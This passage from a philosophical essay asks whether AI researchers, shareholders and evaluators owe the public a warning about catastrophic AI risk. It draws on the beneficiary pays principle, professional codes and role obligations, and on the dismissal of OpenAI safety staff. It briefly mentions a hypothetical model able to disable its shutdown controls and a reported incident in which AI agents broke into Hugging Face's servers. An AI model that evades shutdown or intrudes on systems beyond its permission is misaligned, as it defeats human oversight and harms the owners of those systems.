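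The highway case is more useful here. The two drivers had to remove the hazard or warn people about it. An ordinary AI researcher can't remove the hazard, because the company owns her finished work and somebody else will soon take over the rest, so she has to warn people. Researchers usually mention that they are replaceable as an excuse for carrying on, but being replaceable also means that leaving quietly is not enough. Someone who can remove the hazard, such as a chief executive who could cancel the release, can't discharge her duty just by warning people.

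Warning people about a danger also does not make it permissible to keep adding to it. A man who waves down traffic while throwing ladders into the road has not done enough. Hubinger would say that his work reduces the danger. Whether he should stay at Anthropic depends on whether he is right about that, but he has given the warning either way.

Contributing to a danger creates a duty to take care, so a researcher might also satisfy it without warning the public, as Rolland might have satisfied a jury by keeping Domagala away from the machine. She could work on safeguards or persuade her managers to delay a release. If this removed the danger, nobody would need a warning. If it only reduced the danger, she would be deciding for other people that she had done enough, and they couldn't object to a decision they hadn't heard about.

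She owes this warning to everyone whose life her work puts at risk. It is less clear how much she must sacrifice to give it. She should bear more than the contractor, but less than someone whose own decision would determine whether a catastrophe happened. The philosopher Kenneth Alpern made roughly this point when he argued that engineers must take more care the more critical their part in producing a harm. A lost promotion or an unpleasant year at work would not excuse a pretraining researcher who knew of the test result for staying silent. Losing her livelihood might, especially if she had played a small part and the warning would probably achieve little.

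People outside research can have the same duty. An engineer who designs chips for the largest AI systems, and who believes what Coxon believes, has contributed more to the danger than many people with "researcher" in their job title. The shareholder in the invented case has contributed nothing, so if he owes the public more than the contractor does once he learns of the test, it can only be because he stands to gain from the release.

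## Does profiting from risky AI development create a duty?

Suppose the shareholder and the contractor learn of the test result at the same time. Neither helped build the model, and either could call a journalist, but only the shareholder will be richer if the release goes ahead. Many people would feel that this gives the shareholder less right to keep quiet. The beneficiary pays principle, which holds that people who benefit from a wrong can owe something to its victims even if somebody else committed it, gives that feeling some support. Philosophers have mostly applied the principle to slavery, colonialism and greenhouse gas emissions.

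### Gaining from somebody else's wrong

Butt (2007), in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, defends the principle with a story about four farmers on an island, each of whom needs 200 kilos of a root crop to get through the year. One works hard and grows 700 kilos, while the other three do only enough work to grow 200 each. Then one of those three secretly tries to divert the underground river to her own land, but she makes a mistake that ruins both her crop and a second farmer's. The third, who knew nothing about the plan, harvests 400 kilos instead of 200. The culprit kills herself, and the second farmer will starve unless someone gives her 200 kilos.

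The hard-working farmer can spare the food most easily, but Butt thinks it would be objectionable to make her provide it while the lucky farmer keeps a surplus that came from the act that ruined the victim.

Robert Fullinwider had rejected such duties with a case about a driveway. A man pays a construction crew in advance to repave his drive. An enemy swaps the instructions, and the crew paves the drive next door while both householders are out. Fullinwider says the neighbour would be generous to pay for the new drive but does not have to. Butt replies that the case seems convincing only because the neighbour's choices are to pay everything or nothing. If the work cost £500 and the neighbour would gladly have paid £200, he can pay £200 and be no worse off than if the enemy had never interfered. In Butt's view, beneficiaries never owe more than they gained, and they may owe nothing if the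 wrongdoer pays.

Butt argues that beneficiaries have this duty because someone who condemns an injustice, but won't help to reverse it because she has done well out of it, does not really condemn it. Goodin (2013), in *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing*, gives the more practical reason that making innocent people give up the proceeds of an old wrong takes less information than other responses, so it remains feasible when they are not. Barry and Wiens (2014) object that defenders of the principle have neglected cases in which it is implausible to ask anything of a beneficiary. They tie the duty to benefits that sustain the harm. If you unknowingly buy a stolen bicycle, you sustain the harm by keeping it, because its owner has to walk. But if a criminal poisons the diners at one restaurant and the restaurant across the road fills up, its owner does not keep anyone ill by keeping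 the extra profit.

Critics of the principle, including Robert Huseby, doubt that benefiting from an injustice matters at all. Suppose a fifth farmer on the island also harvested 400 kilos that year, thanks to a freak shower. She is as rich as the farmer who gained from the diverted river, and did as little to deserve it. It is hard to see why only one of them should feed the victim. Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, answers that the beneficiary of an injustice has an extra reason to help its victims, because helping may defeat the wrongdoer's plan and may achieve a weak form of restitution. The first reason is a good one when a thief steals to enrich his son, but it doesn't apply on the island, where the culprit never meant to enrich her neighbour. The second fits the island better. The principle therefore still holds, but as one of several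 reasons for choosing who should help.

### What AI staff gained in 2026

AI researchers agreed to be paid, unlike the man who came home to a new driveway he hadn't ordered. Even Fullinwider allowed that people who knowingly and voluntarily profit from a wrong may have to bear some of the cost.

At Anthropic the sums are very large. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after the biggest initial public offering (IPO) on record, at $83 a share. According to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, the company's filings showed that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion in other share awards. At the offering price, the options were worth

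1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) ≈ $144 billion,

and the other awards about $91 billion more. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the total at $232 billion for a staff of roughly 5,300. That is about $44 million each, in line with the average of over $40 million that Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, reported.

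Individual fortunes vary widely around the average. Cameron cites estimates that nearly every employee has more than $1 million, up to 2,800 have more than $10 million, and 600 early employees have more than $100 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, calculated that each of the seven founders held about $20 billion on 20 November. Each had sold shares worth about $280 million in the offering and kept about seventy times as many. These are paper fortunes that change with the share price, which fell from about $97 to $85 in a day.

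OpenAI did not go public in 2026. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company was seeking private funding at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. Even without an IPO, current and former employees had been able to sell about $7 billion of shares, the Chinese financial journalist 李 reported in August 2026 in *IPO前再套现* (“Cashing out again before the IPO”). Companies also use cash to compete for researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

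### From a gain to a warning

The lucky farmer owes 200 kilos because her neighbour has already lost a crop, whereas the AI catastrophe has not happened. Researchers also have not taken anything they could return. Their money comes from customers and investors, and keeping it would not in itself keep anyone in danger. Goodin and Barry note in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others* that simple restitution is often impossible in real cases, and this case is harder than most because the victims' loss is still in the future.

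The principle also applies only if there is an injustice. If building frontier AI is a reasonable gamble, its builders profit from it much as a surgeon profits from a dangerous operation. *Benefiting from Unjust Acts and Benefiting from Injustice*, an article on historical emissions, objects to versions of the principle that count only gains from unjust acts, because people can benefit from injustice in other ways. This partly avoids the problem, since a researcher might think that no single company acts wrongly, but that the race as a whole is unjust to the public and she gains from it. She would still have to say what the injustice is. If it is that companies endanger people without telling them, those people already have a claim to be told, whether or not anyone is making money.

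Another difficulty is that the natural way to deal with a tainted gain is to give it up or share it. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes, though Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledges are not legally binding. If a founder gave away all $20 billion, he would have no gain left to answer for, but the public would know no more about the danger than before. Coxon, by contrast, warned the public and kept his shares in OpenAI.

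The most promising argument that profit creates a duty to speak doesn't establish a duty to warn. It holds that giving up a gain may sometimes require disclosure. An heir who discovers that a forged will made her rich can't just post the rightful heir a cheque. She has to explain, or he will never know what else to claim. By analogy, AI staff might have to tell the public what their fortunes depend on. But the public could receive its share without being told about the risk of extinction, for example through a fund that paid everyone a yearly dividend from AI profits, as Alaska pays its residents from oil revenue.

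### A shareholder and a short seller

Only the shareholder's gain could give him a special duty. A short seller, a trader who makes money if the share price falls, has seen the same test result, and a public warning would probably make her rich.

Profiting from the release does not seem to be a ground for the duty to warn. If it were, he would have a reason to speak that she lacks. But people are in the same danger whichever of them knows about it, and she would do at least as great a wrong by keeping quiet. Her silence might even be harder to excuse, since she would make money by speaking. Their financial positions affect how much each would sacrifice by warning, but not why either should warn.

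The shareholder has a reason to stop hoping the release succeeds. He could sell his shares, but that would only pass them to someone who hasn't heard about the hazard, and trading on secret information may be illegal.

If profit created a duty to warn, that duty would also extend far beyond AI researchers. By Quiroz-Gutierrez's figures, Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic worth about $316 billion, more than twice the seven founders' combined stakes. Everyone whose pension fund owns Amazon or Google shares gains a little from Anthropic's work. A retired bus driver with such a pension who had read Hubinger's posts would therefore owe the public a warning, which would be strange.

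### Which losses count

Profit matters more when a researcher explains why she kept silent. A factory owner who saves £1 million a year by tipping poison into a river can't plead that stopping would cost her £1 million, because she has no claim to that money. Similarly, when a researcher objects that she would lose her shares by speaking, she is partly objecting to the loss of what she gained by putting other people at risk.

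Suppose she left a software job that paid £150,000 a year for an AI company that pays her £250,000 and has awarded her shares worth £2 million. She warns the public, loses the job and the shares, and spends three months finding work at her old salary. Compared with keeping quiet, those three months have cost her

£2,000,000 + (£250,000 × 3/12) = £2,062,500.

Compared with never having joined, they have cost her

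£150,000 × 3/12 = £37,500.

Butt's limit supports the second comparison, because it depends on whether a beneficiary ends up worse off than she would have been without the wrong. The choice of comparison can decide the case. If a person who helped to create a danger must sacrifice up to £50,000 to avert it, morality can require £37,500 of her, but £2 million is far too much.

This argument undermines her claim to only part of the £2 million. Some of her pay rewards useful work that endangers nobody, though no one could calculate how much. She may also have earned her shares as deferred pay over several years, before she had any reason to think the work was dangerous. If imposing the risk is not wrong, she has a better claim to the money than the factory owner.

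Even then, it seems fairer to expect a sacrifice from someone who has profited from the risk than from the contractor, whose wages come from the landlord. *On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025) argues that the beneficiary pays principle is defensible only as a principle of distributive justice, which concerns how people should share benefits and burdens. Understood that way, it helps us decide who should bear the burden of a warning that somebody already has to give.

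Many of a whistleblower's losses have nothing to do with profit, so they count in full. These include legal bills and the loss of friends, reputation or a work visa that depends on the job. A company can also use employees' financial gains to keep them silent, as OpenAI did until 2024 with exit agreements that put departing employees' vested shares at risk.

Wealth also weakens the excuse, because a person with $40 million can afford to lose a salary. The same is true of a lottery winner, so it doesn't matter whether the money came from AI. Nor does the point apply to a recent recruit whose shares have yet to vest.

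### A stake in the answer

Someone has a conflict of interest when other people rely on their judgement and they have something to gain from judging one way. The usual remedy is to disclose it. A doctor who recommends a drug should mention that she owns shares in its maker, even if she is sure they haven't influenced her.

A researcher with $40 million in Anthropic shares who tells a reporter that the danger is small is in the same position. She may be sincere and right, but the reporter's readers need to know about the shares, and the IPO filing discloses only the founders' holdings, not hers. She can easily mention her shares in one sentence, and she owes that disclosure to anyone who might rely on her. But this is only a duty to disclose a financial interest, so she can avoid it by never discussing the danger.

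It can be hard for outsiders to tell what motive lies behind a statement. In September 2026 Altman called it an “ill-advised moment to go public” (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) described the company as putting safety first. By December, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI had cut its private fundraising targets because investors had shown less interest than it expected. Altman may have meant everything he said about safety, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, so outsiders can't determine his motive from the statement alone.

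The same conflict makes employees' silence less informative. If nearly all of a company's 5,300 employees have at least $1 million in its shares, the fact that few of them raise the alarm is only weak evidence that the rest see nothing alarming.

A researcher who owns shares in her company and stays silent also has reason to distrust her justifications. She may believe that her work makes AI safer, or that a warning would only help less careful rivals. Either belief could be true, but her shares give her a motive to find it convincing. She ought to test her reasoning on someone who understands the field and has no financial stake in it. Pledging the shares to charity doesn't entirely remove the problem, because she will still want the charity to receive as much as possible.

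Profit therefore strengthens a researcher's existing duty to warn, by removing part of her excuse for silence, but it doesn't create the duty. A volunteer who had trained the dangerous model would owe the public a warning for the same reason as her paid colleague, although more of what she stood to lose would count towards excusing her from giving one. The evaluator's salary also matters because the company pays her to look for hazards, and the job she accepted may carry duties of its own.

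## Is machine learning research a profession with duties to the public?

The doctor on the train may have to risk infection for a stranger because she belongs to a profession whose duties still apply outside the hospital. If machine learning research were a profession of this kind, a pretraining researcher might owe the public a warning just because she is a researcher, however little she had contributed to the danger or gained from it.

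### What makes an occupation a profession

Lists of what professions have in common usually include six features: members master specialised knowledge, train for a long time, share an ideal of public service, follow a code of ethics, control who may join, and discipline those who break the rules. Whitbeck (2004), in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, requires only that members master specialised knowledge and use it to protect other people's well-being. The knowledge matters partly because outsiders cannot check the work. Whitbeck knows that a surgeon should not leave instruments inside a patient, but she could not make up for a bad surgeon even by guiding his hand, because she would not know what to do. She therefore thinks outside regulation, though sometimes necessary, is a poor substitute for trustworthy professionals.

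Michael Davis, who proposed the complicity theory of whistleblowing, distrusts the longer lists of criteria for a profession. Sociologists disagree about what belongs on them, and only law and medicine count as full professions on every list. Pay and status are poor guides too, since technical managers have plenty of both but no shared ideal, while nurses have less of both and clearly form a profession. In *Profession and Professionalism*, Davis defines a profession as people in the same occupation who organise voluntarily to earn a living by openly serving a moral ideal. They must serve it in a morally permissible way and hold themselves to more than "law, market, and morality would otherwise require". Physicians organise to cure the sick and comfort the dying, and engineers to help produce safe and useful objects. The definition does not mention licences, so machine learning research isn't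 disqualified just because nobody needs one to do it.

### Machine learning research compared with medicine

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to the principles that doctors learn. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) doubted that the principles would work as well for AI, because AI development, unlike medicine, had no common aim and no fiduciary duties, which require a practitioner to put a client's interests first. It also had no long history of working out what a good practitioner does, no proven methods for turning principles into daily practice, and few legal or professional ways to hold people to account.

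Machine learning research clearly has a body of specialised knowledge, but its practitioners may not share an occupation. Mittelstadt noted that AI developers come from many disciplines, each with its own habits and obligations. Davis thinks chemists and chemical engineers cannot form one profession, because they train in different departments, learn different skills and generally do different work. By that standard, someone who makes training runs faster and someone who tests models for deception may belong to different occupations, even if both call themselves AI researchers.

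The lack of a common ideal is a bigger obstacle. A doctor who moves to another hospital is still there to make patients well. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, but that mission belongs to one company, which can reinterpret it, and a researcher who moves to a competitor leaves it behind. Safety researchers come closer to sharing an ideal. Many would describe their purpose as preventing a catastrophe, whichever company employed them. They might one day form a profession in Davis's sense even if the rest of the field did not.

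Entry to the field and discipline within it have changed little since Mittelstadt wrote. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) pointed out that software engineers need no licence and that several countries do not legally recognise their work as a regulated profession. California has since required reports about catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it places that duty on companies rather than on a profession. A researcher who hid a serious test result might lose her job, but no board could bar her from the field, as a medical board could bar a doctor who did the same.

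Machine learning research is not yet a profession, by the usual criteria or by Davis's definition, but it could become one. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) proposed a professional code modelled on medicine's, and Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police. He found it odd that societies license people who provide public services, but not the people who build systems to replace their judgement.

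Engineering, though, is a better model than medicine for a duty to warn the public. A doctor's duties are mainly to the patients she treats. Whitbeck observes that engineers are responsible for the safety of people they will generally never meet. A bridge designer owes care to every driver who will cross the bridge, even though none of them is her client. AI researchers are in much the same position, since most of the people a dangerous model could kill will never have dealt with its developer.

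### What the codes require

Three US-based professional societies have codes of ethics that could apply to people who build AI: the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the IEEE (which began as a society of electrical engineers), and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, also has one.

| Code | On danger to the public | Whom it binds | Main sanction |
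|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Put public safety first. If someone overrules your judgement and this endangers life or property, notify your employer or client and any other appropriate authority | Members | Loss of membership. State boards, under rules of their own, can also take away an engineer's licence |
| IEEE | Put public safety first, and promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment | Members | Expulsion |
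| ACM | Report signs of risks that might cause harm. If leaders do not act, whistleblowing may be necessary, after careful assessment | Members, though the ACM wrote it for everyone in computing | Expulsion |
| NeurIPS | Consider how the research could cause harm | People who submit papers or take part | Rejection of a paper |

None of these codes plainly requires anyone to tell the public. Under the NSPE code, an engineer reports to her employer or client and then to an authority, such as a regulator. The IEEE code requires disclosure without naming an audience, and under the ACM code whistleblowing is left to the member's judgement. Even so, a member who ran the test in the invented case would breach all three codes by keeping the result to herself. Whitbeck adds that engineering codes commonly give public safety priority over a client's confidentiality, so a promise of secrecy would not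 automatically excuse her.

The codes have less force over researchers who never joined the societies that wrote them. A frontier AI company can hire such researchers, and Mittelstadt noted that expulsion from the IEEE or ACM would not stop anyone from working. He also cited a study which found that the ACM's code had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students. A wider review found that codes changed behaviour only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. The duties could still be real, just as a promise still binds someone who breaks it, but the public has little reason to count on a code that nobody enforces.

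The NeurIPS code is narrower because it covers only research that people bring to the conference. Organisers can ask researchers about the dangers of a paper they submit, and can reject it. They have no such power over tests of unreleased models that a company never writes up, and those are the cases where the public most needs somebody to speak up.

### Creating a duty or recording one

If the ACM deleted its rule on reporting danger, whether its members would be free to keep quiet would depend on whether the code had created the duty to report or merely recorded a duty they already had.

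Whitbeck's account supports the idea that codes record duties. She thinks the most valuable codes grew out of problems engineers met at work, and that special rules get their authority from the responsibilities they help a profession carry out. A doctor must not abandon a patient without finding a replacement, because their relationship is part of the treatment, but an engineer may usually leave a project without finding one. The safety of a bridge does not depend on the engineer's relationship with the people who cross it.

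Physics offers another reason to doubt that duties depend on a code of ethics. According to Whitbeck, the American Physical Society had no such code until 1992, and its first one dealt only with research ethics. Until then, physicists seem to have thought of physics as a discipline, not a profession. The atomic scientists who signed the Franck Report in 1945 nevertheless felt bound to warn the government, and if they were right, they had that duty without a code.

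But if a code only records a duty, the duty must have some other basis. Whitbeck says that anyone who causes a dangerous situation usually bears some responsibility for dealing with it. An engineer who designed the dangerous part would have this duty because she contributed to the danger, even if she belonged to no profession. The code might still make her duty more precise by specifying whom to notify and in what order.

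Davis explains how a code could create new duties. An engineer gets work partly by declaring that she is an engineer, because employers expect engineers to meet certain standards. If she takes the job and ignores the standards, she benefits from other engineers' good reputation without doing her share to maintain it. Davis regards this as cheating in a voluntary practice, and therefore wrong. On this view, professional standards bind everyone who declares membership in the profession, even those who find a particular rule inconvenient.

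This argument is convincing for a licensed bridge engineer, but it barely applies to a pretraining researcher. Her company hired her because she can train models, probably without asking whether she belonged to the ACM. Some AI companies call their staff "research engineers", but that title describes the work and isn't a claim to meet the NSPE's standards. It is also unclear whether cheating of this kind wrongs the public. The cheater's fellow engineers, whose reputation she used, and the employer who relied on that reputation have the most obvious complaint.

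Philosophers have asked more generally whether a role can bind someone who never accepted its terms. Michael Hardimon argued in *Role Obligations* (1994) that people who sign on for a role take on its duties as a package. A new nurse can't later say that she agreed to give injections but not to work nights. People are born into other roles, such as daughter or citizen, and Hardimon thought that these could bind a person without her consent if she would accept the role on reflection. A. John Simmons replied that an institution can't give a duty moral force just by attaching it to a position. The duty needs a reason from outside the institution, such as a promise or the harm that would otherwise follow.

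Simmons's point seems right about titles that people have not chosen. If an AI company renamed its pretraining staff "guardians of humanity", they would not acquire new duties. The evaluator is different because she applied for a job that consists of looking for hazards. Hardimon could say the duty to report them came with the role, and Simmons could say she agreed to report them. They would find it harder to agree about duties that the public expects of evaluators but that are not in her contract.

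### Members who answer to one another

Membership of an organisation can also carry duties, whether or not the members share a profession. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) divides such theories into two families. "Extrema Ratio" views treat whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of individual conscience, taken as a last resort. "Deontic" views treat it as an ordinary duty of members, who have to answer for what their organisation does so that it can correct its own mistakes.

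*Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* (2021) develops the idea of an ordinary duty. It places whistleblowing within an ethics of office, meaning the standards that apply to people because they hold positions in an institution. On this view, officeholders have to examine how the institution works and correct what has gone wrong, so oversight is primarily a job for the institution's members and secondarily one for outsiders.

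This gives ordinary staff a reason to speak that does not depend on professional status. It could apply to a pretraining researcher as much as to an evaluator, because both belong to the company. It also does not require heroism. If all staff routinely report problems through a channel that works, reporting one is an ordinary task, like recording a workplace accident, rather than an act of rebellion.

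But the duty is mainly to answer to other members. An employee who takes a frightening result to the safety committee has met it, and if the committee deals with the result, the public may never hear about it. That is a good outcome if the committee removes the danger, but if it hides the danger, accountability has broken down, and telling the public looks like the last resort that Extrema Ratio views describe. Ceva and Bocchiola think the two families of views work best together, which suggests that the same case can involve both a duty to report inside an organisation and a justification for going outside it.

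An AI company also differs from a public institution because it acts for its owners, and nobody outside voted for it. A police force or a ministry acts on behalf of citizens, so its officers' duty to keep it honest serves the people who gave it power. An AI company's staff may owe one another an honest account of how they use the company's power without owing one to the public. To establish a duty to the public, the argument needs a further claim, perhaps that a company must answer to the public if its product could kill everyone.

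### What technologists owe a shared practice

In the seventeenth century, the Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) begin *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* with this story and argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including AI. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind.

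One argument Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make starts from what they call the global tree of knowledge. Every invention builds on ideas and methods accumulated over centuries, and depends on schools, laboratories and other public goods that people maintain today. People who use these resources take part in a practice with a common purpose, which Francis Bacon described as "the relief of man's estate". Under one of its norms, which the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism, people who draw on the common pool should add to it. AI companies draw on it heavily, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that these companies owe a fair return. They end by saying that technologists who develop advanced technology have special responsibilities because they benefit from a shared human practice.

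The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people owe anything for benefits they merely receive. If your neighbours set up a public address system and you enjoy the music through your window, you don't thereby owe them a day's work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers, unlike the listener, deliberately use public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from the results. A researcher might also object that she was born into a worldwide practice and never chose to join it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that this casts more doubt on whether anyone may force her to contribute than on whether fairness requires her to.

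Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write about sharing benefits and treat people's claims to have risks controlled as a separate matter. Still, their argument might extend to warnings. A researcher who finds that a model can disable its shutdown controls has produced knowledge using methods that other scientists published. If communalism requires her to share useful findings, it would be strange to exempt the frightening ones. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept limits on sharing knowledge that could help people do harm, but the researcher could usually report that the hazard exists without explaining how to reproduce it.

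The first of this extension's two weaknesses is that a technologist can repay the common pool in ways other than warning the public. The original argument is deliberately open about how companies should deliver the benefits, with cheap access, new partnerships and redistribution of the returns as possibilities. A company could give a great deal back in these ways and still leave people unaware of the hazard.

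The other weakness is that a debt to science does not seem to be the main reason to warn people. Suppose the Chamberlens had discovered that their forceps injured one baby in ten, and had hidden this. They would have wronged the mothers who hired them, and the wrong would have been just as serious if the family had owed nothing to earlier surgeons.

The argument also fits AI researchers only loosely. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh define technologists as people and institutions with decision-making authority over a technology, which includes investors and policymakers but may exclude a junior researcher who carries out other people's decisions. Taking part in a practice is different from joining a profession. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a practice as an activity that pursues goods internal to it. Chess is a practice in this sense, but chess players owe the public little. *How Should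 the Concept of a Profession Be Understood* (2016) finds that MacIntyre's idea is not enough by itself to describe a profession.

Taking part in a scientific practice gives researchers a reason not to hide dangerous findings from other scientists. It does less to explain why an ordinary researcher would owe a warning to people outside science.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A lifeguard acquires a special duty by taking the job, whether or not lifeguarding is a profession. Some people at AI companies may acquire one in the same way, and OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety staff in the autumn of 2026 helps to test this idea.

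The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

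OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publicly describe the violations, but it said its work required a high degree of trust.

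Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Wang said the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

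On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny that they dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies while the work went on. Balesni had been trying to arrange commitments between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he consulted board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them. The letter says Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and reported her mistake within minutes. The three also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's latest model to the press.

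Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has given no details that anyone could check, and the three have an obvious interest in their own version. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, and he may still have broken a rule about how to do it.

The dispute illustrates what an occupation lacks when it is not a profession. An established profession has rules on sharing confidential information that no single employer sets, and a body that can hear complaints about members. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. If the letter is accurate, one company was writing the rules, interpreting them and punishing people for breaking them within a few months.

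### From METR to the public

OpenAI's assignment gave Korbak a duty to inform METR, which a colleague in another department did not have. If METR needed a log to understand what the agents had done, and he had permission to provide it, he would have failed in his job by withholding it. So a job can create a special duty to inform outsiders even when no profession imposes one. But METR is not the public, and Korbak could have fulfilled this duty without ever speaking to a journalist.

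The most cautious view is that Korbak owed the duty only to OpenAI, which paid him and set his tasks. Whitbeck discusses a distinction that supports this view. The philosopher John Ladd used "official responsibility" for what a person must do because she holds a particular post. An organisation can transfer an official responsibility from one person to another. OpenAI could have given the METR work to another employee at any time, and METR's need for information would not have entitled Korbak to continue.

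The lifeguard example shows why the cautious view is too narrow. The council that employs him can change his shifts, close the beach or abolish his post. But while he is on duty and the flag is flying, the council cannot release him from his duty to save a swimmer by ordering him not to, because the swimmers went into the water after the flag told them that somebody was watching.

An AI company signals to the public that it is checking for danger when it publishes a safety report saying that its evaluators have tested a model for dangerous abilities. If the company in the invented case cites the evaluator's tests as a reason for confidence but hides the results, it is using her work to reassure the people she was supposed to protect. That gives her a stronger reason to correct the record than the contractor has.

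One objection to comparing evaluators with lifeguards is that swimmers choose to enter the water, whereas hardly anyone reads safety reports and a catastrophe would kill people who had never heard of the company. But people can rely on an evaluator indirectly. Mittelstadt warned in 2019 that when companies commit themselves to ethical principles, they give policymakers a reason not to regulate. If legislators leave a danger alone because they believe a company's evaluators are dealing with it, the public loses a protection it might have had. Residents of a block of flats are in a similar position if the landlord decides against smoke alarms because he employs a night watchman. They may not know that the watchman exists, but they depend on him to notice smoke more than they depend on a passer-by.

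Company lawyers and auditors already have duties to the public. The online business ethics encyclopedia CEBE describes them as gatekeepers, who must uphold the law or accounting standards even when this hurts the company. An internal auditor who discovers false accounts can't defend herself by saying she was only working for the company, because the purpose of her job is to stop it from misleading people. An AI evaluator's job has a similar purpose if the company is sincere about safety. If the company created the job only for show, the evaluator may have been deceived about its purpose, but the public is still relying on her.

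An auditor who loses her job, however, is still an accountant bound by her profession's standards at her next employer, whereas an evaluator's role ends with her job. Her duty need not end completely with it. If it did, a company could end an inconvenient duty by dismissing the person who has it, which would be alarming. A lifeguard who realises on his way home that he has left up the flag showing that the beach is guarded must go back or telephone somebody, although his shift is over. Likewise, an evaluator who has left must correct a reassuring report if she knows that it misdescribes her tests, because people may still be relying on it, but she has no continuing duty to look for new hazards.

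The duty is limited to what the job covers. If a company hires an evaluator to test whether a model could help make biological weapons, people can rely on her judgment about that, but not about whether superintelligence will escape human control. Her job gives her no special reason to announce a general fear like Coxon's. It may not require her to warn the public about a weapons hazard either. Whitbeck distinguishes obligations, which require particular acts, from responsibilities, which require people to achieve an end by whatever means suit the situation. The evaluator is responsible for safety, so she should first try to get the hazard fixed or the release stopped. If the company refuses, warning the public may be the only means she has left.

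Nobody relies on the pretraining researcher in this way. Her job is to make the model more capable, and no safety report presents her as a check on it. If Ceva and Bocchiola are right about membership, she may have a duty to report problems internally. Her job alone gives her no duty to warn the public, but her contribution to the model may give her one.

An evaluator's duty to the public depends a good deal on what her company has told people. If a company publishes no safety reports, promises nothing, and has its evaluators report only to the chief executive, nobody outside relies on them. On this argument, they therefore owe the public less than evaluators at a more open company do. Yet people who live with the danger have, if anything, more to complain about when a company tells them nothing. Any such complaint must be based on their own claim to know about risks that others impose on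 them, not on the evaluator's job.

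## Does the public have a right to know about risks imposed on it?

The people an AI company endangers never agreed to the danger. If the company needs a justification for putting them at risk, it may also have to tell them about the risk. Unlike arguments based on the researcher's contribution, profit or professional role, this one is based on what people in danger can demand of those who endanger them.

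### Wronging someone without harming him

In *The Realm of Rights*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) imagines playing Russian roulette on a man without his knowledge. The gun does not fire, and he never finds out. Thomson sees no reason to think she has harmed him, but thinks she still acted wrongly, because she imposed a high risk of death on him and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible.

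Some philosophers reply that the risk was itself a harm. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, argues that this is true in a small range of cases at most. On a standard account, an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been. If a housemate plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman and the gun doesn't fire, she wakes up no worse off. She may be frightened and buy a lock if the housemate later confesses, but the housemate had already done wrong, whether or not those harms followed. By the same reasoning, an AI company can't defend a reckless release by pointing out that no one was harmed.

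It is harder to say whether the man in Thomson's example had a right not to have the risk imposed on him. She thinks we can explain why imposing it was wrong without appealing to such a right. Suppose a landowner throws a log into a highway. A neighbour who walks there every morning might trip over it, but so might a man who is in Hong Kong that day, if he changed his plans and flew in. If everyone had a right against every risk, the landowner would have infringed the rights of anyone who could conceivably have tripped. We could limit the right to high risks, but we would then have to decide how high a risk must be to count.

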